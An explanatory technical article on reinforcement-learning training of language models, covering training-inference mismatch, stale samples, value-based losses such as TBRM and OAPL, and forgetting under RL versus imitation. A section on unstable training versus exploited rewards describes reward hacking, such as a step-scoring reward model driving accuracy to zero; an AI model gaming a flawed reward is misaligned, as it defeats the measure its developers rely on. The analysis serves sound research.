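A method's tolerance for stale samples also depends on the system. M2PO coped with much staler samples in Tian and colleagues' experiments, but became unstable in Huang and colleagues' tests with samples up to 12 updates old. Huang and colleagues suggest that their system was harder to handle because it mixed samples of different ages and changed the weights partway through responses. They also deliberately ran this test on older GPUs that are prone to larger differences between engines.

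### When importance weights are not enough

In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) tested whether weighting tokens by their importance ratios is enough to keep a run stable. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.000001. Each update used a new batch, but the inference engine received new weights only every 64 updates.

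All four methods in the test used importance weights. Plain policy gradient had no other protection, and CISPO capped the weights at 5. Both suffered large drops in training accuracy at 8 and 32 billion parameters, and CISPO also collapsed at 1.7 billion. GRPO with PPO-style clipping avoided collapse, as did the team's own method, Proximal KL, which penalises token probabilities for moving away from those of a recent copy of the model. Proximal KL also learned faster than GRPO, with the 8-billion-parameter model reaching 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates, compared with 640.

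A second test allowed samples to be 4 or 16 updates old and made four updates per batch. At a learning rate of 0.000005, plain policy gradient was competitive on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the 4-billion-parameter model declined sharply when samples could be 16 updates old. At 0.00001, even the smaller model made little lasting progress, and with the 16-update limit it later declined.

These results help explain why removing clipping lowered GRPO's score by only about one point on Qwen3-8B-Base in an earlier experiment. That run made four updates per batch, so its samples were never as old as those in the 64-update test. Bai, Yao and Zhang's first test also generated text in an 8-bit format but trained in BF16, which adds a numerical mismatch. The declines therefore show that importance weights can fail when old samples and a numerical mismatch are both present, but not how much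 each contributed.

### Removing the mismatch or correcting for it

The simplest engineering fix is to change the number format. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has eight times finer precision and a smaller range. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that using FP16 for both training and inference made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

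One experiment compared BF16 and FP16 precision on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should therefore eventually get the model to solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Capping the importance weights of individual tokens raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent collapse. Discarding whole responses with extreme weights kept training stable, but accuracy rose slowly and stopped at 95%. With FP16, a plain importance-weighted policy gradient reached 99%.

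FP16 can't represent numbers much above 65,000, which may cause problems in very large models. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that it didn't prevent collapse in their runs, and it only delayed collapse in Huang and colleagues' asynchronous tests. The second result is unsurprising, because asynchronous training uses samples from older versions of the model, and better rounding doesn't change that.

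The mismatch depends on whether the engines agree, so lower precision can also work. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that when generation used 8-bit numbers and training used BF16, the mismatch was larger in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using the 8-bit format in both engines removed the part of the mismatch caused by the difference in formats.

Batch-invariant kernels are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. VeXact combines them with shared model code to remove the mismatch completely, but the fixed order rules out some optimisations that make inference fast.

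Ma and colleagues proposed routing replay for mixture-of-experts models. It records the experts the inference engine used for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. This halved the KL divergence between the engines and slowed training by only 3.45%. The table shows the best average scores on four mathematics tests for two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained for up to 180 steps with one update per batch.

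| Method | Instruction-tuned version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2%, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7%, collapsed at step 105 |
| GRPO with capped weights | 66.2%, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2%, stable |
| GRPO with routing replay | 71.8%, stable | 70.7%, stable |
| GRPO with both | 70.1%, stable | 69.2%, stable |

Capping the weights gave no benefit once routing replay had removed most of the mismatch. However, *PR2* (2026) points out that when the router changes during training, replaying its old choices may keep the gradient from reaching the experts the router would now select.

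Corrections to the update still tune the model for the training engine, but users receive answers from the inference engine. Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss in performance the deployment gap. Only engineering fixes that bring the two engines into closer agreement can close it. Algorithmic corrections are still necessary for stale samples, which remain off-policy even when both engines compute identical probabilities.

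Smaller updates help with both problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small, so the mismatch isn't just a fixed level of rounding noise. They suspect that large updates move the model into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects. Their method keeps the full learning rate until some time after response length jumps, then halves it at regular intervals. This stabilised training and raised peak accuracy on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

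### Unstable training or a faulty reward?

An evaluation score can fall even when the optimiser is working, because the reward it is raising may no longer match quality. In the earlier experiment with a reward model that scored each reasoning step, accuracy fell to zero because writing more steps earned more credit, a problem that a more precise number format wouldn't have fixed.

Response length doesn't distinguish the two problems, since it rose sharply both in that experiment and before Zhang, Li and colleagues' runs collapsed. The proxy reward is the best clue because it usually behaves differently in each case.

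| | Unstable training | Exploited reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Usually falls with the evaluation score | Keeps rising or stays high |
| Mismatch or uneven weights | Often grow before the collapse | Need not change |
| Smaller updates | Can prevent the decline | Mostly delay it |
| Remedy | Better numerics, fresher samples, smaller steps | A better reward, or less optimisation of the current one |

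Developers can check whether instability or the reward caused a decline by resuming from a checkpoint saved before it began, with matched engines, fresh samples and the same reward. If the decline disappears, instability was the likely cause. If the proxy reward rises again while independent evaluations get worse, the reward is at fault. Developers should compare the two runs at similar levels of proxy reward, because a run that learns more slowly may not have reached the exploit yet.

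Numerical failure and reward exploitation are harder to separate with a reward model than with a verifier. An unstable update can make the model produce text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, and that text might receive a high score by accident. The next updates would then reinforce it, turning a numerical failure into reward exploitation. Fixing the instability doesn't remove the risk of reward exploitation. A run that once collapsed at step 300 may now continue for thousands of steps, which gives the optimiser more time to exploit errors in the reward model.

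## Learning values from stored data instead

Value-based methods learn how much reward each action can lead to, which doesn't depend on which model produced the data. In principle, they can therefore store every sample and train on it many times, whereas samples from other models distort a policy gradient.

### Action values and Q-learning

The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token. Action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

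Q(s, a) = r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that follows. For the last action, the right side of the equation is just r. Q-learning starts with arbitrary predictions and moves the left side towards the right side, one recorded step at a time. Once the predictions are accurate, the policy picks the action with the highest value.

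In the earlier example, the second and third responses share an opening token, and only the second response earns a reward. Suppose the stored data contain both. Q-learning learns from the second response that its final token is worth 1, and then that the shared opening is also worth 1. The failed third response doesn't lower the opening's value, because the equation uses the value of the best next token, whichever token the older model chose. The exact critic gave the same opening 0.67, because a critic predicts how well the current model will do, including its mistakes.

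Q-learning needs only the situation, the action, the reward and what came next from each record, so there is no importance ratio to compute. The data must still include the relevant actions. If no stored response succeeds, Q-learning can't learn that success is possible.

### Why stored data can make the predictions diverge

Q-learning is reliable when a table holds a separate value for every action in every situation. There are too many possible texts for such a table, so a network has to generalise from some texts to others. Combining this generalisation with bootstrapping (using the method's own predictions as targets) and off-policy data creates a risk, and researchers call the combination the deadly triad.

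A tiny example shows how it fails. One situation leads to another, which ends the episode, and neither gives any reward. A network with a single parameter w predicts a value of w for the first situation and 2w for the second. Both values should be 0, so the correct setting is w = 0. If w starts at 1, the first prediction is 1 and its target is 2. With a step size of 0.1, an update raises w to 1.1, but this also raises the target to 2.2. After 100 updates on this transition alone, w is about 13,800.

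On-policy data would prevent this failure, because every visit to the first situation would lead to a visit to the second, where the target is 0 and an update cuts w by 40%. Stored data may contain too few of those second steps. Keeping the values in a table would also prevent the failure, because changing one value would not change the other. So would using the actual final reward as the target.

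The deep Q-network reduces the problem by computing its targets with a frozen copy of the network. For a language model, that would mean keeping another network with billions of parameters in memory, which Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues consider too wasteful (*ShiQ*, 2025). An older alternative, Bellman residual minimisation, minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation by adjusting both sides. In the example, the difference is 2w − w, so the loss is w² and training moves w to 0.

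When the next situation is random, residual minimisation needs two independent samples of what follows the same action to get an unbiased gradient, as Lianfa Li (2026) explains in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*. Text generation avoids this problem because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result. If an agent uses tools, however, the next situation can be random again.

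### When actions are tokens

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that value-based methods are hard to apply to pretrained language models because these models are policies, and their outputs don't predict reward. Starting from random action values would discard everything the model had learned. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) consider reinforcement learning on language tasks completely infeasible without starting from a pretrained policy.

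Late rewards are another difficulty because Q-learning passes a reward back one step at a time. The first update affects only the last token, and the next reaches the token before it. With a table of values, a 1,000-token response would need 1,000 updates before the reward affected its first token. Clavier and colleagues expect neural networks to behave similarly.

The Bellman equation also takes the highest of perhaps 100,000 predictions at every step, and the highest of many noisy predictions is usually an overestimate. A KL penalty reduces this overestimation by replacing the maximum with a smoother average. It also ties action values to the probabilities the model already produces.

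### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the KL-penalised objective has an exact optimum. With π_ref as the reference policy, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward:

R(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

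expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

In the three-response example with β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the second response's probability of 0.2 by e², or about 7.4, and leaves the other two unchanged. Z is then 0.7 + 1.48 + 0.1 = 2.28, and the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. The drift is 0.47 nats. The two failures keep their original ratio of seven to one because they have the same reward.

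Nobody can calculate Z for a real model because it is a sum over every possible response, so training has to find the best policy another way.

### A loss that works on any data

Rearranging the formula for the reward gives an identity that holds for every response:

R(y) − β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = β ln Z

The right side is the same number for all responses to a prompt. The table confirms this for the example.

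| Response | Reference | Reward | Best policy | Log ratio | Reward − 0.5 × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.82 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.18 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.82 | 0.41 |

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call this property generation consistency. They prove that, among policies that can produce the same responses as the reference policy, only the best one has it. At the start of training, the log ratios are all zero and the last column would read 0, 1, 0. Training can therefore look for the best policy by making the column constant, with the squared loss

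(R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − c)², where c = β ln Z

The best policy makes this loss zero for each response separately. The responses can come from an older version of the model, another model or a person, and their source affects only how much weight each one gets. The data must still cover the responses the model might generate. If the second response were missing, the loss would not determine its probability.

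The loss contains a probability ratio only inside a logarithm, so it avoids the huge values that made exact importance weights unusable. The logarithm of 21,000, the ratio in the earlier example, is about 10.

The remaining unknown is c, and the methods differ mainly in how they deal with it. Direct preference optimisation trains directly on human comparisons. It applies the same formula to both responses in a pair and subtracts one result from the other, which cancels c.

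The loss is also closely related to the policy gradient. Its gradient is proportional to

−(R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − c) × ∇ ln π(y)

so a training step moves the model in the direction of ∇ ln π(y), multiplied by an advantage that shrinks as the model approaches its target. Tang and colleagues show that on fresh samples this is, on average, the ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty. The two methods differ only on off-policy data. In a small simulation with samples from the reference policy, the penalised policy gradient failed to converge to the best policy, while the squared loss reached it.

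### Reading logits as action values

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) gets the unknown constant from the model's own logits. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name. Under a KL penalty, with values measured in units of β, the Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r/β + ln π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

V(s) = ln(the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions a)

V(s) is a smooth maximum of Q(s, a) over actions, and the best policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A language model turns logits into probabilities in the same way, so its logits can serve as action values without a second network.

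For each token, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) − r/β − ln π_ref(a | s) − V(s′)

Since Q(s, a) equals ln π(a | s) + V(s), each token's difference contains +V for the text before it and −V for the text after it. Adding the differences over the whole response cancels every V except the one at the prompt x:

V(x) + ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − R(y)/β

TBRM minimises the square of this sum. This loss is the earlier consistency loss scaled by β, with V(x) in place of the unknown constant. TBRM needs no reward for individual tokens, and the final reward affects every token at once.

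Suppose the logits in the example start as the logarithms of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The TBRM loss is zero for all three responses when the second logit has risen by R/β = 2 and the others haven't changed. Converting these logits to probabilities gives 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04, as before.

Yuan and colleagues prove that minimising the loss leads to a nearly optimal policy whichever model generated the data, provided that the network can represent the solution and the data cover it well enough. Their bound depends on how much two policies differ in how often they visit individual situations, rather than in how likely they are to produce whole episodes. In many problems, this avoids exponential growth with episode length. It helps less with text, because each situation is everything written so far. Its probability is therefore already a product over tokens, and the mismatch can still grow exponentially.

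They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 math problems. The models generated new rollouts for every update, so the experiments don't test learning from stored data. The table gives average scores over six math benchmarks, calculated from the individual results.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
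| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM's lead is about one point in each comparison. The paper says that it "consistently outperforms" PPO and GRPO, but with the larger model, for instance, PPO scored 25.4% on AIME 2024 and single-rollout TBRM scored 24.1%. TBRM's advantage in memory and time is clearer. With one rollout per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO, because it has no critic, and took 22.5% less time. It was also 3.1 times faster per step than GRPO with four rollouts, though it scored about a point lower.

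Lianfa Li tested a simple change to the loss on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The new loss takes the summed differences for each response and subtracts their average over the other responses to the same prompt, which cancels V(x). It then combines the result with the original loss. Accuracy on training rollouts rose from 61% to 73%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 55% to 56%.

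### Other methods based on the same identity

ShiQ, the method of Clavier and colleagues, applies its loss to the span from each token to the end of the response, so it can use rewards given partway through. It also corrects for arbitrary shifts in a pretrained model's logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V by 5. Because of these shifts, a loss that treats the logits as action values would start changing the model even if every reward were zero. ShiQ avoids this by measuring V relative to the reference model's V.

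Clavier and colleagues used ShiQ to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere entirely on stored responses. On two sets of chat data, ShiQ reached about the same reward as contrastive policy gradient, another off-policy method, and both beat direct preference optimisation. ShiQ beat both other methods on BFCL-V3, where a model calls functions over several turns. The team did not test PPO or GRPO, so the results don't show how training on stored data compares with the usual approach. A learned reward model scored the chat responses, and the team acknowledges that ShiQ's only safeguard against flaws in such a model is the KL penalty.

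KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), by Brown and colleagues, shows how similar the two families can be. It learns action values from fresh rollouts, and its updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that penalises distance from the previous policy instead of clipping. The team trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar drift. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, so this is weak evidence.

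AGRO, by Tang and colleagues, estimates the constant by averaging over other responses to the same prompt. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. When trained on fresh samples, a version of AGRO with an extra gradient term improved accuracy by 7%, compared with 4% for a penalised policy gradient using the RLOO baseline. When all the training data came from the starting policy, AGRO reached a higher peak than the penalised policy gradient, while a policy gradient with no penalty eventually crashed.

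The strongest evidence for reusing old samples comes from Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their method, OAPL, takes the version of the model that generated the samples as the reference policy. It estimates the constant from a group of G responses as

β × ln((exp(R₁/β) + … + exp(R_G/β)) / G)

On three mathematics competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL scored higher than one trained with GRPO. OAPL sent new weights to the machines generating its samples only every 50 updates, while GRPO's samples were at most one update old.

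In a programming experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on two large batches of responses, with four passes through the second. Its samples were up to about 400 updates old. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a model trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO, and used about 200,000 rollouts to DeepCoder's 650,000. Some of DeepCoder's rollouts had a shorter length limit, but counting each of those as half a rollout still gives 580,000. The loss may not account for the whole reduction in rollouts, because the runs differed in other ways. Ritter and colleagues dropped problems that the starting model never solved and reported the best of four checkpoints.

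### Why policy gradients remain the default

Yuan and colleagues suspect that developers avoid value-based methods because they associate them with unstable bootstrapping. Newer losses such as TBRM remove that problem, but their measured advantage hasn't been large enough to justify replacing a working system. TBRM's lead over GRPO was about one point, and the largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters. Policy-gradient methods have also gotten better at using old data. Mu-GRPO, for example, trained on samples up to 1,024 updates old.

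Value-based methods save the most time when generating text is the bottleneck, and researchers disagree about how often it is. Brown and colleagues kept KLQ on-policy because they thought generation doesn't usually limit language-model training. That may have been true of short summaries, but generation took most of the time in Zhu and colleagues' agent runs.

Offline learning uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the model being trained. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on human comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons themselves, and that samples from the model being trained add none. The paper proves that if reward models and policies are equally expressive and training is perfect, learning a reward model first leads to the same policies as training directly on the comparisons.

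In practice, offline and online training give different results. All runs trained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the direct preference optimisation loss. Offline runs used the human comparisons. Online runs sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and used the best and worst as a pair. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

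| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% |
| Offline, one pass | 49.7% |
| Offline, two passes | 52.2% |
| Online, one pass | 56.1% |
| Offline, then online | 59.3% |

The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple rule for judging can be learned from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well under that rule. Offline training has to choose among all policies, including many that would not do well under any simple rule. In support of this, using a larger reward model to pick the best of several summaries did not improve the results, but using a larger model to write the summaries did.

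If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes two tests of this. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The other test scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference text, so a perfect judge would have to know that text. Online training gave no benefit there, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline training. These results fit the explanation well, although they come from small models and variants of one task.

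The experiments support using a separate judge on the model's own responses rather than relying only on a fixed set of comparisons, but they don't support policy gradients specifically. The online runs sampled all their summaries before training on them, so the samples became outdated as the model changed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how recent the samples must be. OAPL works in a similar way, with large batches of the model's own responses and a separate source of reward.

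### Where training stops

Under a fixed KL penalty, the best policy depends only on the reward, the reference policy and the penalty's weight β, not on where the training samples came from. A value-based method that learned perfectly from stored data would therefore exploit the same reward errors as a policy gradient on fresh samples.

Suppose, as before, that a reward model wrongly gives the third response a reward of 1.5. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives that response a probability of 48% and raises the good second response from its original 20% to 35%. With β at 0.2, the third response gets 86% and the second only 14%, so the model is worse than before training.

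The penalty also determines where training ends. In the example with correct rewards and β at 0.5, if training converges, drift levels off at 0.47 nats however long the run continues. A very weak penalty has little effect on the end point. For example, Yuan and colleagues used a β of 0.002. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy at that β multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵⁰⁰.

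Without a penalty, the expected reward keeps rising until the model gives only the highest-scoring responses. In the example, the model would always give the second response, a drift of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. With a verifier, many responses may share the top score. If the starting policy succeeds with probability p, it can learn to succeed every time with a drift of ln(1/p) by keeping its successful responses in their original proportions. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, so its optimum is usually a single response. If that response is 1,000 tokens long and the starting policy gives its tokens a geometric mean probability of 80%, always producing it means a drift of about 223 nats.

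No practical run gets that far, so the drift of an unpenalised run depends on when it stops and how large its updates are. The same is true of penalised methods that keep replacing the reference policy, as OAPL does. If each round in the example reached its optimum with β = 0.5, the second response's probability would be 65% after one round, 93% after two and 99% after three.

Fresh samples can also move a model faster. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced about half of the fresh samples with stored ones from earlier in the run. Both versions gained about the same reward for a given amount of drift, but the one trained only on fresh samples drifted further and improved more in the same number of updates.

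## How far training moves the model from its starting behaviour

Without a penalty, a policy-gradient objective does not keep a model near its starting policy. PPO's clipping limits the change within each batch, but small changes can still add up to a large one over a whole run. Several experiments have nevertheless found that reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities less than imitation does. The usual explanation is that training on fresh samples favours solutions close to the starting policy. Work from 2026 suggests that this protection exists but is weaker and less general than the first papers implied.

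### How small steps add up

KL divergence is at its minimum when two policies are identical, so a very small change costs almost nothing. For a small change d in a single parameter,

KL ≈ ½ × F × d²

where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the parameter affects the model's probabilities. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive the version for many parameters, in which F becomes a matrix. For changes this small, the order of the two policies makes no difference.

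For small shifts, the KL divergence from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the shift. Moving a choice between two answers from 50/50 to 50.7/49.3 gives a KL divergence of about 0.0001 nats. Moving it ten times as far, to 57/43, gives 0.0098 nats, about a hundred times as much.

Suppose a run makes 100 updates, each 0.0001 nats from the previous policy. If the updates all point in the same direction, the model ends up 100 times as far from its start as after one update. Drift in nats grows roughly with the square of that distance, so it is 10,000 times as large, or about 1 nat. If the directions are independent, most of the movement cancels, so the distance grows only tenfold and the drift is about 0.01 nats.

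Real updates combine a consistent signal with sampling noise. Even if the consistent part is only a tenth of each step's length, it contributes as much drift as the noise after 100 steps, and ten times as much after 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to errors in a learned reward. Random errors on individual responses largely cancel, but if the reward model always overrates the same habit, every update moves the model in the same direction and the resulting drift grows with the square of the number of steps.

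Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Path Not Taken* that an on-policy update can move the policy only a bounded KL distance, which they describe as a one-step leash. Each step starts from wherever the last one ended, so the limit on each step is a poor guide to how far the policy moves in total.

### Why fresh samples might favour nearby solutions

Suppose the second and third responses in the running example, which have starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, are both correct. A model that always answers correctly and keeps their original ratio gives the second response 67% of the time and the third 33%. Its drift is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. A model that gives only the third response is just as accurate, but its drift is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

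If a model gives one response twice as often as another, training it on its own samples should help preserve that ratio, because it sees the first response twice as often. Imitation can preserve or change the ratio, because it copies the proportions in its examples. If the person writing the examples prefers the rarer response, the model learns to prefer it too.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make this precise with a projection lemma. Let p be the starting policy, S the set of correct responses and p(S) their total probability. Sampling from p and discarding every wrong response leaves each correct one with probability p(y)/p(S). The lemma states that, of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from p. The proof takes one line. For any policy q that gives only correct responses,

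KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) + ln(1/p(S))

The last term is the same for every such q, and the other term is zero only if q keeps the original proportions. In the example, the last term is 1.20 nats. If q gives only the rarer response, the other term adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

Their theorem extends the lemma to a whole training run. It treats policy-gradient training as a repetition of two moves: find the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy, then fit the model to it as closely as the model allows. The process converges to the always-correct policy with the least drift from the start, given these assumptions:

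- There are finitely many possible responses, and each is simply right or wrong.
- The policies that the model can represent form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and each of them gives every response some probability.
- At least one of those policies is always right.
- Each round fits its target exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

Neural networks don't generally satisfy the second assumption, a limitation noted in the paper. The second and third assumptions also conflict if taken literally, because a policy that gives every response some probability must sometimes be wrong, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches.

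The last assumption matters even in the simplest case, since an ordinary gradient step moves the model only slightly towards its target. If the three-response model follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the logit of each correct response rises in proportion to that response's probability, so the more common one's advantage grows. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, the two correct responses have probabilities of about 92.5% and 6.5%. The drift is then 1.35 nats, compared with the minimum of 1.14 nats needed for that accuracy.

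*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple one-token classifier and finds that imitation can damage earlier skills even when every example is correct, because the model also fits the examples' style. Reinforcement learning avoids that damage in the same classifier, provided that the classifier starts out giving equally good answers equal probabilities and training follows exact gradients.

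The argument also depends on ties in reward, which are common with a verifier but rare with a reward model. Under a learned reward without a penalty, there is usually no equally good alternative closer to the starting model.

### *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in practice by measuring catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities while a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Imitation training used worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

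Before and after training, the researchers tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. A single comparison could favour whichever method had better settings, so they trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old tasks. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks barely changed as the new skill improved. Imitation reached similar accuracy on the new task but reduced scores on the old tasks much more, most of all in the mathematics experiments.

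To look for a cause, the team built a toy task on which they could train a small network to convergence hundreds of times. The network saw handwritten digits and had to answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the team measured how much of that skill it lost. When they plotted this forgetting against KL divergence, the results followed a single curve, whichever method had trained the network. The fit had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the same kind of fit on the language models.

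These figures are KL divergences with the starting policy as the first argument, the reverse of the usual order, measured on prompts from the new task. The order made little difference in the toy task, where the usual one gave an R² of 0.93. In the language models, part of the correlation may simply reflect a difference between two groups of runs. The reinforcement learning runs had low drift and little forgetting, while the imitation runs had more of both.

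Better evidence comes from an intervention on the toy task, in which the team calculated the correct labelling closest to the starting network's own answers and trained a network to imitate it. This network kept more of its old skill than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off between old and new skills as reinforcement learning itself. This suggests that, in this task, retention of the old skill depended on the distribution the network learned, and policy gradients were only one way to reach that distribution.

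Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples and learns from failures. Either difference could explain the smaller drift, and a four-way comparison on the chemistry questions separated their effects.

| Source of responses | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
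| Other models | Imitation | SimPO, which contrasts good and bad responses |

Both methods in the first row reached a given accuracy with less drift and less forgetting than both methods in the second, which suggests that training on the model's own samples is the cause. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not test online algorithms that learn from off-policy samples. Much large-scale training now works this way because it is asynchronous.

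### *Retaining by Doing*

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown puzzle. They then averaged the change in score across the other two tasks plus competition mathematics and two safety tests. For imitation, they used only correct examples written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives percentage-point changes for the two larger models. A negative loss means the other abilities improved on average.

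| Model and task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

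These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, but removing it barely changed the results, except for Llama models on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE learned less than GRPO and also forgot little, so GRPO's method of computing advantages doesn't explain the difference either.

The team then varied how fresh the samples were. Imitating correct answers written by the starting model still caused severe forgetting. Imitating answers the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting, and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary imitation. This suggests that samples need not be perfectly fresh, which is encouraging for asynchronous training.

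The poor results from training on the starting model's own answers don't fit the minimum-drift argument well. By the projection lemma, those answers with the wrong ones removed are the closest target that is always correct. Yet when the 1-billion-parameter Llama model imitated them on IFEval, its KL divergence from the starting policy was 52.4, against 2.6 with GRPO. The model probably fit the particular answers instead of learning the distribution they came from, since it had at most five per prompt and went through them twice at a fairly high learning rate. Training toward a nearby target can therefore still move the model far from where it started, and fresh samples may help partly by preventing this kind of overfitting.

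Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between drift and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, tasks and methods, and some large exceptions. The small Llama model had a KL divergence of 70.6 after GRPO training on Countdown but showed no forgetting. A small Qwen model trained to imitate its own answers on MMLU had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points on other tasks.

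One explanation treats the model's output distribution as having two peaks, one for old behaviour and one for the new task. Imitation raises the probability of the new examples by lowering it elsewhere, including at the old peak. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so it can shift the new peak towards higher reward while leaving the old one in place. In a simulation that started with two peaks, imitation lost 12% of the overlap with the old behaviour, while reinforcement learning lost almost none. When the model started with a single peak, imitation lost less than reinforcement learning, 64% compared with 70%. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the new task moved further from anything the model already did.

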